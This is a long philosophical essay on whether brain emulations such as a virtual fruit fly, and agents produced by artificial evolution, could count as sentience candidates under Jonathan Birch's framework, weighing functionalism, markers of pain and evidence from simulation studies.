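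Later work has strengthened the case for flies. Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025), in *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, used light to activate different classes of sensory neuron. Only one class, in the abdomen, made flies both flee at once and avoid the place afterwards. These neurons respond to a probe at 40°C, and their strongest connections are to cells that carry signals up to the brain. However, *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, which reports that flies share some of the basic circuitry behind human emotions, says that its results are not informative about conscious feelings.

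An emulated animal is less likely to be sentient than the animal itself, because the animal may not be sentient and, even if it is, the emulation may not be. Suppose, for illustration, that a mouse is 90% likely to be sentient and that, if it is, a faithful emulation has a 20% chance of being sentient too. The emulation is then 18% likely to be sentient, which would be hard to ignore. If a fly is 20% likely to be sentient, the same calculation gives only 4% for its emulation. But the main neurological case for insect sentience already assumes that sentience depends on the general kind of computation a brain performs. If that is why a fly is sentient, a copy of its brain is more likely to be sentient too. If we raise the emulation's chance from 20% to 50% in the case where the fly is sentient, the emulated fly is 10% likely to be sentient.

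### Whether the material matters

The best-known argument for the fourth premise is David Chalmers's thought experiment from the 1990s. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices, each of which responds to every input exactly as the original did. The person therefore behaves the same throughout, and still says that coffee smells wonderful when the whole brain is silicon. If the experience is gone by then, it either vanished when one particular neuron was replaced or faded while the person went on sincerely calling it vivid. Chalmers finds both possibilities less plausible than the experience surviving.

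Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* collects several replies to Chalmers's argument. Ned Block objects that it begs the question. If experience depends on living material, then it does fade, and the person might not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Others doubt that any device could match a neuron as exactly as the argument requires. Neurons signal partly through nitric oxide, which diffuses freely through cell membranes, and Rosa Cao points out that a replacement would have to detect it at an unfeasible number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so it is hard to separate a cell's signalling from its metabolism. If silicon parts inevitably work a little differently, the person's behaviour will change too, and Chalmers's dilemma does not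 arise.

These replies show that the thought experiment doesn't prove functionalism, but they weaken Birch's premise less, because it requires only that functionalism might be true. The objection about matching neurons applies to the second premise as much as to the fourth. If nitric oxide affects how an animal behaves, an emulation without it will not behave like the animal, and Birch's argument will not apply to it.

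The silicon brain in the thought experiment also differs physically from an emulation on an ordinary computer. Each silicon neuron is a separate device connected to the same neighbours as the cell it replaced, while the emulation is a set of numbers in memory that processors keep updating. Someone could therefore accept that the silicon brain would be sentient but deny that the emulation would be.

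The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to this position. It equates consciousness with how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A computer's relevant parts are its electronic components, not the neurons they simulate, and in a conventional machine those components form only small or weakly integrated wholes. The theory therefore implies that even a perfect emulation of a human brain on such a machine would not have the brain's consciousness, though the same network built from physically connected artificial neurons might. Critics reply that nobody can calculate the theory's central quantity for a real brain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also showed that, according to the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person. The theory is a good reason to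 care which hardware an emulation runs on, but it would defeat Birch's premise only for someone almost certain that the theory is correct.

John Searle objects that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything. One reply is that the storm would be wet for simulated people caught in it. Seth answers that this assumes simulated people have experiences, which is the point in dispute. A better reply is that simulating some processes does produce them. A simulated calculator, for example, really adds. Seth accepts that simulating a process produces it if the process is itself a computation, whereas rain and digestion depend partly on materials such as water and food. But the comparison with a storm cannot show whether consciousness is more like adding or digestion.

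Seth has a separate argument that consciousness is like digestion. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body. Its predictions about the body serve mainly to keep the body alive, and he links how good or bad emotions feel to this regulation. The regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves, so no clear line separates what a brain does from what it is made of. An emulated fly has nothing comparable at stake, because if it fails to find food, some numbers change but the computer keeps running.

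A supporter of emulation could add a simulated metabolism to give the fly something to regulate. Seth would reply that a simulated metabolism is no more a metabolism than a simulated storm is a storm. But his account explains why feelings are useful to living things more convincingly than it explains why only living things could have them. He says that his arguments do not disprove computational functionalism, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. Emulations are a mixed case for him because they copy the brain more closely than other software does, but run on the kind of hardware he thinks least likely to support consciousness.

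Tom McClelland argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) that both camps overestimate the evidence. He points out that everything scientists know about consciousness comes from organisms, and that no theory explains why any brain process should be conscious at all. Experiments on people might show that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, but they cannot show whether broadcasting would be enough in something that isn't alive. A marker that is evidence of consciousness in an octopus might therefore not be evidence of it in a machine. McClelland's argument is about future AI built on current principles, but the same difficulty applies to emulations.

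If McClelland is right, emulations could fail Birch's first condition for a sentience candidate, that there be a realistic possibility of sentience. But an emulated mouse would reproduce the mechanisms behind a mouse's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, and several serious theories imply that such mechanisms are enough for sentience. McClelland also allows that people can learn enough about artificial sentience to guide their decisions while staying agnostic about artificial consciousness.

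### When the builders tune the model

Birch exempts neuron-by-neuron emulations from the gaming problem, but actual models are not pure copies. Their builders fill gaps in the neural map with adjustable numbers, and often choose values that make the model behave like the animal. This isn't gaming in Birch's sense, because the builders want a working model of a fly and aren't trying to make it seem sentient. But it can weaken the evidence as gaming does, because the model's behavior may reflect how it was tuned.

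Evolution also tuned the animal's brain by its effects on behaviour, so tuning alone cannot be the problem. Evolution favoured wound-guarding for its benefits, such as faster healing. A builder who rewards movements that look like wound-guarding can get them from a much simpler mechanism that does not represent an injury.

How much fitting weakens the evidence depends on what the builders fitted and how many parameters they could adjust. Shiu and colleagues tuned their model to respond to sugar, so that response is partly their own doing, but they did not tune it to make bitterness suppress the response. Fitting a model to recordings of neural activity, as BAAIWorm's builders did, is less of a problem than fitting it to the markers themselves. The safest approach would be to adjust the model using physiology and ordinary movement, freeze all its parameters, and only then test whether it guards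 an injury or weighs a danger against a reward.

The worm network that walked in a fly's body is an extreme example of behaviour produced by training. It appeared two weeks after Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

### How much can be missing

Every model so far leaves something out, and Birch's argument covers only complete emulations. There is probably no fixed percentage of neurons below which we can no longer infer from the animal that its emulation is a sentience candidate. People born without a cerebellum, and so without most of the usual neurons, are still conscious, but damage to a small area of the brainstem can end consciousness. The proposed standard for a minimal emulation allows a model to omit 5% of the neurons. In a fly's brain that is about 7,000 cells, which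 is more than there are in the entire central complex, the structure most important to the case for insect sentience.

A better test is whether the mechanism that explains the marker in the animal is also present in the model and produces the behaviour there. A model can have the animal's wiring and still fail this test. Minnick and colleagues' model fly had a complete mushroom body, but most of its main cells kept firing when there was no odour.

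Some mechanisms also operate below the level of whole neurons. When *C. elegans* steers towards a smell, different parts of a single neuron's axon track the position of the head and the strength of the smell, and the cell combines the two. A model that treats each neuron as a single point cannot steer in this way, although it might steer by some other means. Seth describes new statistical measures of whether small-scale details improve predictions of a system's large-scale behaviour. In principle, researchers could use them to find out which details an emulation can safely omit. But the measures concern the prediction of activity, so the result would not settle the matter for someone who thinks that feeling depends on the chemistry itself.

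Experiments on headless insects show how much behaviour a partial nervous system can produce. Jones and colleagues stimulated damage-sensing neurons on one side of the abdomen in intact and headless flies, for one second at a time. Intact flies doubled their walking speed within half a second and often jumped. Headless flies never walked in a coordinated way, but they kicked and groomed the stimulated part of the abdomen, much as an animal tends a wound.

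Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, give another example. After repeated shocks that they cannot escape, many animals stop trying to get away even when escape becomes possible. Experimenters have produced this apparent despair in headless cockroaches and in rats with severed spinal cords. An emulation of only the lower circuits behind this behaviour could seem to suffer without including any of the structures that make the whole animal a sentience candidate.

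### The markers in a current fly model

Eon's fly is a useful test case because the company has described what it built and left out. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that sensory events stimulate chosen neurons in a model of the brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the activity of a few output neurons sets commands such as "turn" or "groom", and controllers trained to imitate real flies turn these commands into movements. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The simulated visual system is so far "somewhat decorative", with little influence on what the fly does.

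The table compares this fly against the eight criteria for pain and two further markers used for insects. The evidence on real flies includes a Yale study of how they choose between calories and taste, reported in Lab Manager, and research on the effects of stress, summarised in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*.

| Marker | Living insects | Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that detect damage | Adult flies have them in the abdomen | Absent. Its inputs include taste, touch and vision, but not injury |
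| Brain regions that combine the senses | Present in all adult insects | Has the wiring, but has not shown that the copied regions do the same work |
| Pathways from damage detectors to those regions | Flies have neurons that carry the signal to the brain | Absent, because the model has no nerve cord. A model with one could have them |
| Painkillers or the animal's own chemicals change its response to harm | Some drugs do, but they also affect movement and learning | Could not show it without a model of those chemicals |
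| Trade-offs between harm and reward | Hungrier flies accept more bitterness for calories | Not shown. Bitterness can suppress feeding, but the fly has no hunger to weigh against it |
| Flexible protection of an injury | Some caterpillars tend the exact site of a wound | Partly built to imitate. The wiring triggers grooming and a trained controller supplies the movements, but the cause is dust and not injury |
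| Learning about harm, beyond simple conditioning | Flies can learn a link between two events separated by a gap | Could not show it without learning |
| Seeking painkillers when injured | Hardly anyone has tested this | Could not show it without injury, drugs and learning |
| Pessimism about ambiguous signals | Stressed flies and bees show it | Could not show it without learned expectations and a lasting mood |
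| Helplessness or loss of motivation after stress | Flies stop trying to escape or lose interest in rewards, with less serotonin and dopamine in the brain | Could not show it without lasting internal states |

Grooming and the effect of bitterness come closest, but neither is good evidence. Dust on the antennae does no damage, and a trained controller supplies the grooming movements. Bitterness could suppress feeding simply because one signal inhibits another, which is how the apparent trade-off in *C. elegans* turned out to work. In living flies, the brain adjusts such responses to the animal's needs. Hungry flies are less likely than well-fed ones to jump away from extreme heat, and the difference disappears when experimenters remove the head. A programmer could give Eon's fly a "hunger" setting that weakened the effect of bitterness, but the programmer would have designed the resulting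 trade-off.

Eon's fly therefore does not satisfy Birch's second premise, so his argument gives no reason to call it a sentience candidate. In its technical account, Eon Systems describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration, not as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

Minnick and colleagues' model comes a little closer to being a sentience candidate, since it has a nerve cord and some capacity to learn. But it learned properly only after the researchers weakened some of its synapses by hand, and this kind of adjustment makes a marker harder to interpret.

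The lack of learning affects more than one row of the table. An animal must learn what places or colours signal before it can prefer the place where it received a painkiller or treat an ambiguous colour as a sign of something bad. Even the bumblebees that accepted hotter pads for sweeter food were relying on memory, because Crump and colleagues report that they made similar choices when neither heat nor sugar was present. Flies in Jones and colleagues' experiment avoided the place where they had been stimulated for at least 30 seconds after the stimulus ended, and avoided it more strongly with each trial. In Eon's brain model, the effect of an input on a neuron fades within a fraction of a second. Without changes in its synapses, the network could retain a trace of a bad experience only through loops of neurons that keep each other firing.

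A system that cannot learn might still feel. People with severe amnesia form almost no new long-term memories, but they still feel pain when injured. A highly detailed copy of a fly's brain whose synapses cannot change might feel something yet fail most of the tests for sentience. Researchers would then have to rely on whether it contained the right mechanisms, and theories disagree most about which mechanisms those are.

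Eon's fly probably does not count as an investigation priority either. Snails are a priority because hardly anyone has looked for the relevant abilities, and a search might find them. The fly model lacks most of these abilities because its builders left them out, so further study of the same program is unlikely to change the conclusion. A version with a nerve cord, working neuromodulators and synapses that change with learning would deserve a new assessment before anyone ran experiments on it.

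### Copies, speed, resets and faults

Birch sees an opportunity for emulated brains, which might replace living animals in experiments. But he worries that if the emulations are sentient, experimenting on them without limit could cause "an explosion of suffering". He expects people to dismiss the possibility that they are sentient, as people have long done with insects, because a virtual fly or mouse cannot speak for itself and seems to be made of the wrong material.

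A laboratory has to breed, house and feed its mice, but it can copy an emulation like any other file, so experiments could use far more emulations than mice. If functionalism is true, running an emulation faster would also fit more experience into each hour. A thousand copies running at 100 times normal speed for one hour would live through 100,000 hours between them, or more than 11 years. Philosophers disagree about whether two identical runs contain twice as much experience as one. The dispute matters less when the copies meet different conditions, or receive different random inputs as Minnick and colleagues' 20 virtual flies did, because the runs then diverge.

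The assumption about speed is also questionable. Seth notes that in the standard theory of computation, only the order of steps matters, not how long they take, whereas timing may matter in a living brain. If consciousness depends on physical timing, an emulation running much faster than the animal's brain might feel nothing, or something unlike what the animal feels.

Resets could reduce an emulated animal's suffering or add to it. Researchers could stop an emulation at the first sign of distress and restore an earlier state, which they cannot do with a living mouse. The restored animal would have no memory of the distress and no lasting effects from it, but the distress would still have happened. Researchers could also use resets to inflict the same injury on the same animal thousands of times, each time as if it were the first, whereas a living animal would get used to the treatment, wear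 out or die.

The first emulations of any species will probably contain serious errors, some of them harmful. A misread transmitter, like the one in Minnick and colleagues' fly, could leave a sentient emulation in constant pain if it fell in a circuit that normally damps pain. The emulation's behaviour might not reveal this, especially if the faults also affected its movements or the modeller had connected only a few output neurons to the body. In nature, an animal with such defects would often die early, but a program runs until someone stops it. Tests designed for healthy animals could easily miss the problem, so the absence of markers is least reassuring in early, faulty versions.

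### An emulated human

An emulated human could say what it was feeling. Its words would be better evidence than those of a language model, because they would come from a copy of the processes that produce a person's own reports and not from training on other people's descriptions. It could also report faults that no animal could describe, such as numbness, a missing colour or a pain with no obvious cause, and it could ask the researchers to stop.

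A human emulation's reports would not settle the dispute over whether consciousness depends on what a brain is made of, however. A perfect copy of someone's brain would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because the original would have said the same. If we assume the emulation felt anything at all, its reports would be most useful for comparing one version of it with another. A system that remembered a human life and could refuse to take part in an experiment would also raise questions of personhood and consent that an emulated mouse would not.

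## Artificial evolution and whether it could produce sentience candidates

Birch argues that artificial evolution could produce sentience candidates even if nobody intended it to. Nobody designs a brain in this process, or copies a naturally evolved one as in brain emulation.

### How the algorithm works

Most versions repeat the same steps:

1. Encoding: each agent has a genome, usually a list of numbers that sets the connection strengths, or weights, of a small neural network.
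2. Evaluation: each agent acts in the simulated world and receives a score, its fitness.
3. Selection: the program keeps the agents with the highest scores, or gives them a better chance of reproducing.
4. Variation: the program copies their genomes with small random changes, called mutations, and sometimes mixes the genomes of two parents.
5. Repetition: the new generation goes back to step 2.

In an example small enough to work through by hand, an agent visits four feeding pads, each with some sugar and some heat. Its genome is two weights. The agent multiplies the sugar by the first weight and the heat by the second, adds the results, and feeds if the total is above zero. Feeding raises the agent's fitness by the pad's sugar and lowers it by twice the pad's heat, which stands for damage.

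Pad A has 4 units of sugar and 1 of heat, B has 4 and 3, C has 8 and 3, and D has 1 and 2. Feeding at A or C is therefore worth 2 points, while B costs 2 points and D costs 3. The first generation has random weights:

| Agent | Sugar weight | Heat weight | Pads where it feeds | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | A, B, C, D | −1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | A, B, C | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1.0 | None | 0 |
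| 4 | −0.5 | 1.0 | B, D | −5 |

The program deletes agents 1 and 4 and makes a mutated copy of each of the others. In the copy of agent 2, a random mutation changes the heat weight from −1.0 to −1.5. This new agent feeds at A and C but not at B or D, and scores 4, the highest possible fitness. It accepts a heat of 3 when the sugar is 8 but not when the sugar is 4. In an animal, this behaviour would look like a motivational trade-off, one of the markers of pain.

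Real studies use the same loop with longer genomes. Bernard, Bredeche and André (2020), in *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium*, evolved simulated robots that hunted in pairs. Each robot's neural network had 59 neurons: 49 for input, 8 in a hidden layer and 2 that drove the wheels. Each of the robot's 410 genes set one weight in the network. Birch uses this study to illustrate how simple such agents are, but mistakenly says that each robot had 410 neurons. In every generation, the researchers scored each of the 20 robots in a population over 25 trials, kept the best 10 and added 10 mutants, which differed from their parents in about two weights on average.

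Two robots had to stay in contact with the same prey to catch it. A "stag" was worth twice as much as a "boar", but every population started out hunting boars. With one stag and one boar in the world, none of 30 populations switched to stags in 6,000 generations, because a mutant that went for the stag had no partner. With nine stags and nine boars, the robots had to keep track of each other to choose the same animal. They evolved to circle each other, and 12 of the 30 populations switched. When mutations could also duplicate a robot's whole network, pairs evolved in which one robot led and the other followed, and 22 populations switched. The researchers had not rewarded circling, leading or following.

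### Learning, and evolution without a target

Each of these robots keeps the same weights for its whole life, so it never learns, though its descendants may hunt better. Other researchers evolve the ability to learn. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), each of 150 agents inherits its network's structure, starting weights and learning settings. Each agent practises for 100,000 time steps before the researchers score it. Its offspring inherit the starting weights, with mutations, but nothing it learned. Over 400 generations, selection therefore favours agents that learn well.

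Learning can also guide evolution, which is called the Baldwin effect. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) describes the first computer model of this effect, which Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published in 1987. The genome had 20 switches, and only one of about a million combinations was useful. Without learning, an agent with most of the switches right did no better than one with none right. An agent that could try out settings during its life was likely to find the combination if its genes already set most of the switches correctly, so having most of them right became an advantage.

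This matters because several markers of sentience depend on learning. But a network with fixed weights can sometimes still learn. A recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself, can hold a record of past events in that activity alone, and in 1994 Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer evolved small networks that learned this way. Bernard and colleagues' robots have no such feedback, so Birch is right that they don't learn.

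Studies also differ in how they decide which agents reproduce. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, distinguishes explicit fitness functions, which reward particular behaviours, from implicit ones, which reward only the outcome of a task. Some worlds have no fitness function, and an agent reproduces if it gathers enough resources and dies if it runs out. In others, the agents copy themselves. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, evolved small language models that reproduced their own genomes and mutated through copying errors, whereas an outside program did the copying and mutating in the hunting study.

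One aim of such work is open-ended evolution, in which a system keeps producing new and more complex results. *TerraLingua* (2026) attributes the failures of older systems to worlds too simple for adaptations to build on one another. This matters for Birch's argument because he imagines a rich world and very long runs. If evolution stalls early, more computing time will not produce anything like an insect.

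### What has evolved so far

In 1994 Karl Sims used artificial evolution to create virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, whose bodies and neural controllers evolved together. He selected them for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light, and in other runs made pairs compete for a cube. Many moved in ways that looked strikingly animal-like. They could also exploit weaknesses in the scoring. A tall creature could reach a high speed by falling over, so Sims had to prevent this before scoring creatures on walking.

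Avida, another system from the 1990s, evolves short computer programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) notes that its rewards come from outside the population, because experimenters decide which calculations earn a program extra resources. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine logical operations of increasing difficulty, and the hardest evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only the hardest, it evolved in none. Later researchers have started without a designed ancestor. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which self-copying programs arose from interactions between pieces of random code.

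Sims's creatures and Avida's programs did not learn during their lives, and nothing could injure them. Recent simulated worlds are harsher. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes populations of more than 60,000 agents that evolved without a fitness function. Each agent was controlled by a small neural network that had no memory and did not learn. It needed water, energy and "biomass", sensed its own reserves, and lost health if it ran short, grew old or was attacked. On one map, food built up inland, where there was no water. Agents with a compass evolved to travel inland for food and return to the water, while those without one usually wandered inland and died. Agents that could see attacked less often than blind ones, but about three-quarters of their attacks killed.

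Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, come closer to evolving something like an emotion. Their simulated prey and predators start life with random networks and have to learn how to behave. Their genes determine what they learn to seek or avoid, through a reward calculated at every step:

reward = *w*₁ · food eaten + 0.01 · *w*₂ · effort + 0.1 · *w*₃ · nearness of prey + 0.1 · *w*₄ · nearness of predators

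Each agent inherits the four weights from its parent, with mutations, and keeps them for life. Prey with a negative *w*₄ learn to avoid predators, which the researchers call fear. After nearly 500 prey generations, most prey had this fear in three of five runs. In the other two, most were attracted to predators. They were also strongly attracted to one another, perhaps because grouping protected them.

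The researchers then replaced the predators with pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched them, a serious loss when agents needed 20 to 30 units to reproduce. Yet in all five runs that avoided extinction, the agents evolved an attraction to the pitfalls. Food tended to be left uneaten around them, and the energy gained from it apparently outweighed the risk.

Ge and Cheng built a world of up to 10,000 cells, each with its own network. Hunger rises at every step, and a cell dies when its hunger reaches 150 or its energy reaches zero. They compared evolution alone with two combinations of evolution and lifetime learning over 50,000 generations. The populations that learned scored higher during training. But when the researchers froze the networks and made saved populations compete, which population won depended heavily on the training runs they came from.

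| System | Learning within a lifetime | Internal needs | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard and colleagues | None | None | None |
| Montes-Gonzalez | Short-term memory, fixed weights | "Hunger" and "fear" counters, which cannot kill | None |
| Bejjani and colleagues | None | Water, energy and biomass | Loss of health, death |
| Ge and Cheng | In two of three versions | Energy and hunger | Loss of energy in fights, death |
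| Kanagawa and Doya | Yes, from scratch | Energy | Loss of energy at pitfalls, death from predators |

None of these agents is a sentience candidate by Birch's standard. Kanagawa and Doya's agents come closest, since they learn, need energy and can come to harm, but their networks are tiny and their "fear" is one inherited number. In all of these systems, damage lowers a total for the whole agent without injuring any part of its body, so wound-tending cannot evolve. Even learning is still missing from much of the field. *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents* (2026) has "plastic" networks in its full title, but its algorithm does not let them change during an agent's life.

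### The convergence argument

Birch asks us to imagine a much larger experiment, in which agents with networks about as complex as a fruit fly's brain evolve for thousands of generations in a realistic virtual world. Although no one designed them to, the agents start to tend their wounds, avoid places where they were hurt, and weigh danger against reward.

Birch rejects the likely objection that the agents are merely mimicking insects, because neither they nor their ancestors have ever encountered one. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages arrive at similar solutions to the same problem, as bats and birds did with flight. Birch thinks the agents may have converged on an artificial form of sentience, and that we should treat them as sentience candidates. As with emulations, he needs to assume only that sentience without living tissue is a realistic possibility.

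This is a good answer to the gaming problem, as long as the agents have had no contact with animals or human descriptions of them. That condition may become harder to meet. The agents in *TerraLingua* are large language models, which have learned from human writing how people describe pain. If such agents evolved to complain of their injuries, convergence would not be the best explanation.

The argument is weaker against the explanation that the agents evolved the behaviour without the mechanism that matters for sentience. The agent in the worked example trades off heat against sugar with two multiplications and an addition. Avoiding a place takes more computation, but a program could do it by keeping a running score for each location. A reflex that moves a limb towards whichever touch sensor detects damage would look like wound-tending, and headless flies can still do much of this kind of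 grooming.

Montes-Gonzalez gives a clear example of evolution reaching one outcome through several mechanisms. Pairs of robots had to find a patch of food that they could detect only when they were on it, and each could send its partner a simple signal. In three separate runs, the robots evolved to spend 57%, 59% and 60% of their time on the food. In one run, a robot signalled when it was on the food. In another, the robots signalled almost constantly when they were off it, so that each could tell where the other was. In the third, they never signalled and searched alone. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that all three pairs had evolved the same ability.

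Birch could reply that his agents are as complex as a fly and show several markers together. Both facts strengthen his case, but a large network can still produce each marker through a separate simple rule. McClelland, who mentions artificial evolution as one possible route to conscious machines, would add that even a complex shared mechanism proves little outside living things.

### What the designer puts in

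A designer could also put the markers there without meaning to, most obviously by using a fitness function that gives agents points for touching an injury. An implicit fitness function, or none, avoids this problem.

The choice of genes is a less obvious influence. Kanagawa and Doya's agents could evolve a fear of predators only because their genome included a number, *w*₄, for a feeling about predators. But the researchers did not decide whether that number would be negative, and in two of the five runs most prey ended up with a positive one. The result was therefore informative, even though the researchers chose the range of possible results.

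Variable names can also mislead by suggesting feelings when nothing else in the program does. Montes-Gonzalez's robots have a "fear" input that starts high and falls by 0.1% at each control step, whatever happens to the robot, so it works more like a clock. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes learning as a process that maximises "pleasure" and minimises "pain", but in the program these are high and low values of a reward function.

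Bodies and senses also determine what can evolve. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that pointed to the food, signalling disappeared. If a designer built a world in which rubbing a wound made it heal faster, agents would probably evolve to rub their wounds. I don't think this defeats Birch's argument, because natural bodies and environments also determine which behaviours are beneficial. It matters more whether the designer supplied the problem or the solution. Evolution can even undo a solution that doesn't work. In another version of the experiment, the robots started with a built-in reflex to avoid obstacles, which interfered with meeting at the food, and evolution weakened it in all three runs.

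### Whether avoiding damage requires feeling

Selection depends on what agents do, regardless of what happens inside them. If two agents avoid damage equally well and only one feels pain, they will leave the same number of descendants. Selection can therefore favour pain only if the mechanism that produces it does something useful that a simpler mechanism does not.

In animals, pain may well do more than a reflex could. It could let an animal compare very different needs, such as food and safety, and learn from a single injury in a situation its ancestors never faced. If so, artificial agents that face equally varied problems might evolve a mechanism with the same function, and a functionalist would have some reason to expect feeling to come with it. But a reflex is enough if an agent's world contains only one kind of hazard, which looks the same in every generation. The pitfall experiment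 also shows that selection doesn't always make agents avoid what damages them.

The convergence argument depends heavily on the simulated world being rich enough. Agents that evolve wound-tending in a small world with a few fixed dangers would, at most, be worth investigating. The case for sentience would be much stronger if the agents faced new dangers throughout their lives and handled them all with the same internal system.

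### A more demanding marker

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed a marker that such a system would be more likely to show, called unlimited associative learning. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define it by five abilities:

- learning about combinations of features, such as a black and yellow object that buzzes and has a certain smell;
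- learning about things that are new to the animal and trigger no reflex;
- second-order conditioning, in which an animal that has learned that a sound predicts food can then learn that a light predicts the sound, and so on in long chains;
- trace conditioning, in which the signal ends before the outcome begins;
- quickly revising how good or bad something is when its consequences change.

The learning is "unlimited" in the sense that no animal could live long enough to form all the associations it is capable of forming.

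Ginsburg and Jablonka list eight capacities that they think are together enough for consciousness in a living organism. Such an organism shares information widely among its internal systems, binds features into whole objects, attends selectively, represents the world and its own body, connects events over time, evaluates things as good or bad, acts through a body, and distinguishes itself from everything else. They argue that unlimited associative learning requires all eight. On this view, finding that an organism can learn this way is indirect evidence that it has all of them.

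Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute unlimited associative learning to most vertebrates, to octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and to some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. They think that sea slugs and nematode worms lack it. The evidence is incomplete even for rats, because experimenters have tested the component abilities separately rather than together.

No agent in the table comes close. Kanagawa and Doya's prey learn how to move, but their genes fix for life how good or bad it is to be near a predator, and the program itself identifies the predators when it calculates the reward. Their learning algorithm is also a standard one that people designed. If agents with such an algorithm passed all five tests, much of their success would be due to engineers rather than evolution. For Birch's convergence argument to apply, the ability to learn in this way would have to evolve as well.

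Critics have questioned the marker even for animals. *The learning-consciousness connection* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2021) responds to nine commentaries. Masciari and Carruthers accept that conscious humans have all eight capacities, but see no agreement on whether these explain consciousness or how much each could be reduced before consciousness disappeared. Brown and colleagues think that consciousness also needs higher-order thoughts (thoughts about one's own mental states). Irvine and Godfrey-Smith suspect that the marker identifies a new cognitive ability rather than sentience. Irvine suggests looking instead for an animal that represents itself acting in space.

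People can also learn a good deal unconsciously, as Birch pointed out in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, his review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book. Trace conditioning is the most disputed case. In an experiment by Clark and Squire, people learned to respond to a tone that came shortly before a puff of air only if they noticed that the tone predicted the puff. But *Fishnition* cites evidence that trace conditioning can work when experimenters mask the signal, and in patients in a vegetative state. Birch and colleagues reply that nobody has shown all five abilities together without consciousness. That is a fair defence, but it means that finding only two or three of them in an evolved agent would be little evidence of sentience.

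The marker has a further problem when applied to artificial learners. Birch and colleagues claim only that their eight capacities are enough for consciousness in living organisms. They accept that people might build a machine that has unlimited associative learning but few of these capacities. They argue that such a machine would not refute their claim, because its ability would derive from its conscious designers. An artificially evolved agent doesn't fit clearly into either case, because people designed its environment but not the way it learns.

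They also discuss networks in which signals travel only forwards, without the two-way signalling that they think consciousness involves. In theory such a network could achieve unlimited associative learning, but they see no reason to think that one could realistically have evolved. That reasoning does not carry over to simulations, because Bernard's and Bejjani's teams both used networks that only feed forwards, so evolution in their simulations could not have produced any other kind. Researchers who used this marker on evolved agents would also have to check the network's structure.

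### Experiments that would help

Evolved agents have a great advantage over animals as subjects because researchers can record everything about them. They can save every ancestor, trace a behaviour back to the mutations that produced it, and rerun evolution from any point. In Avida, Lenski and colleagues traced step by step the line of descent that led to the hardest operation.

Researchers can also remove one internal mechanism at a time. Montes-Gonzalez tested what the robots' signals did by switching them off and, separately, by scrambling the direction they seemed to come from. The second test was needed because a network that normally receives a constant input may fail without it, regardless of what information the input carries. In the pair that signalled from the food, switching the signals off reduced the time on the food from 59% to 46%, and scrambling their direction reduced it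 to 35%. Neither change made any difference in the pair that never signalled. A similar test could show whether an agent's wound-tending, place avoidance and trade-offs all depend on one evaluative mechanism or each depend on a separate reflex.

Tests in conditions that the agents' ancestors never faced are especially useful, because selection cannot have shaped a response to them. When Montes-Gonzalez moved the robots to a larger arena, the pair that signalled from the food lost only 5% of its score, while the solitary searchers lost 36%. A test for sentience could use a simulated painkiller. Experimenters could injure an agent, block its damage signals in one part of its world, and see whether it came to prefer that part. If no ancestor had encountered a painkiller, evolution could not have built in that preference. An ordinary learning program might still acquire it, so the result would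 be more informative when combined with evidence about mechanisms.

Researchers could run the same world with agents whose networks are far too small to contain any plausible basis for sentience. This might be the most informative control, as well as the one that needs the least computing power. If these agents evolved the same markers, the markers would be almost useless as evidence of sentience in that world. Birch's argument would be much stronger if only large recurrent networks evolved them, and did so in many independent runs. Many runs are needed because outcomes vary so much, but Montes-Gonzalez and Ge and Cheng did only three for each main condition.

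### Selection through harm

Many of these experiments would injure agents on purpose. The process that creates the agents also relies on harm, because when agents must survive to reproduce, selection works through hunger, injury and early death. In an emulation, by contrast, suffering would be a by-product of an experiment or a fault. If feelings help agents avoid damage, selection could favour those that suffer more intensely. It would favour contentment only if contented agents left more offspring, and an agent that was hungry or afraid all its life might reproduce very well.

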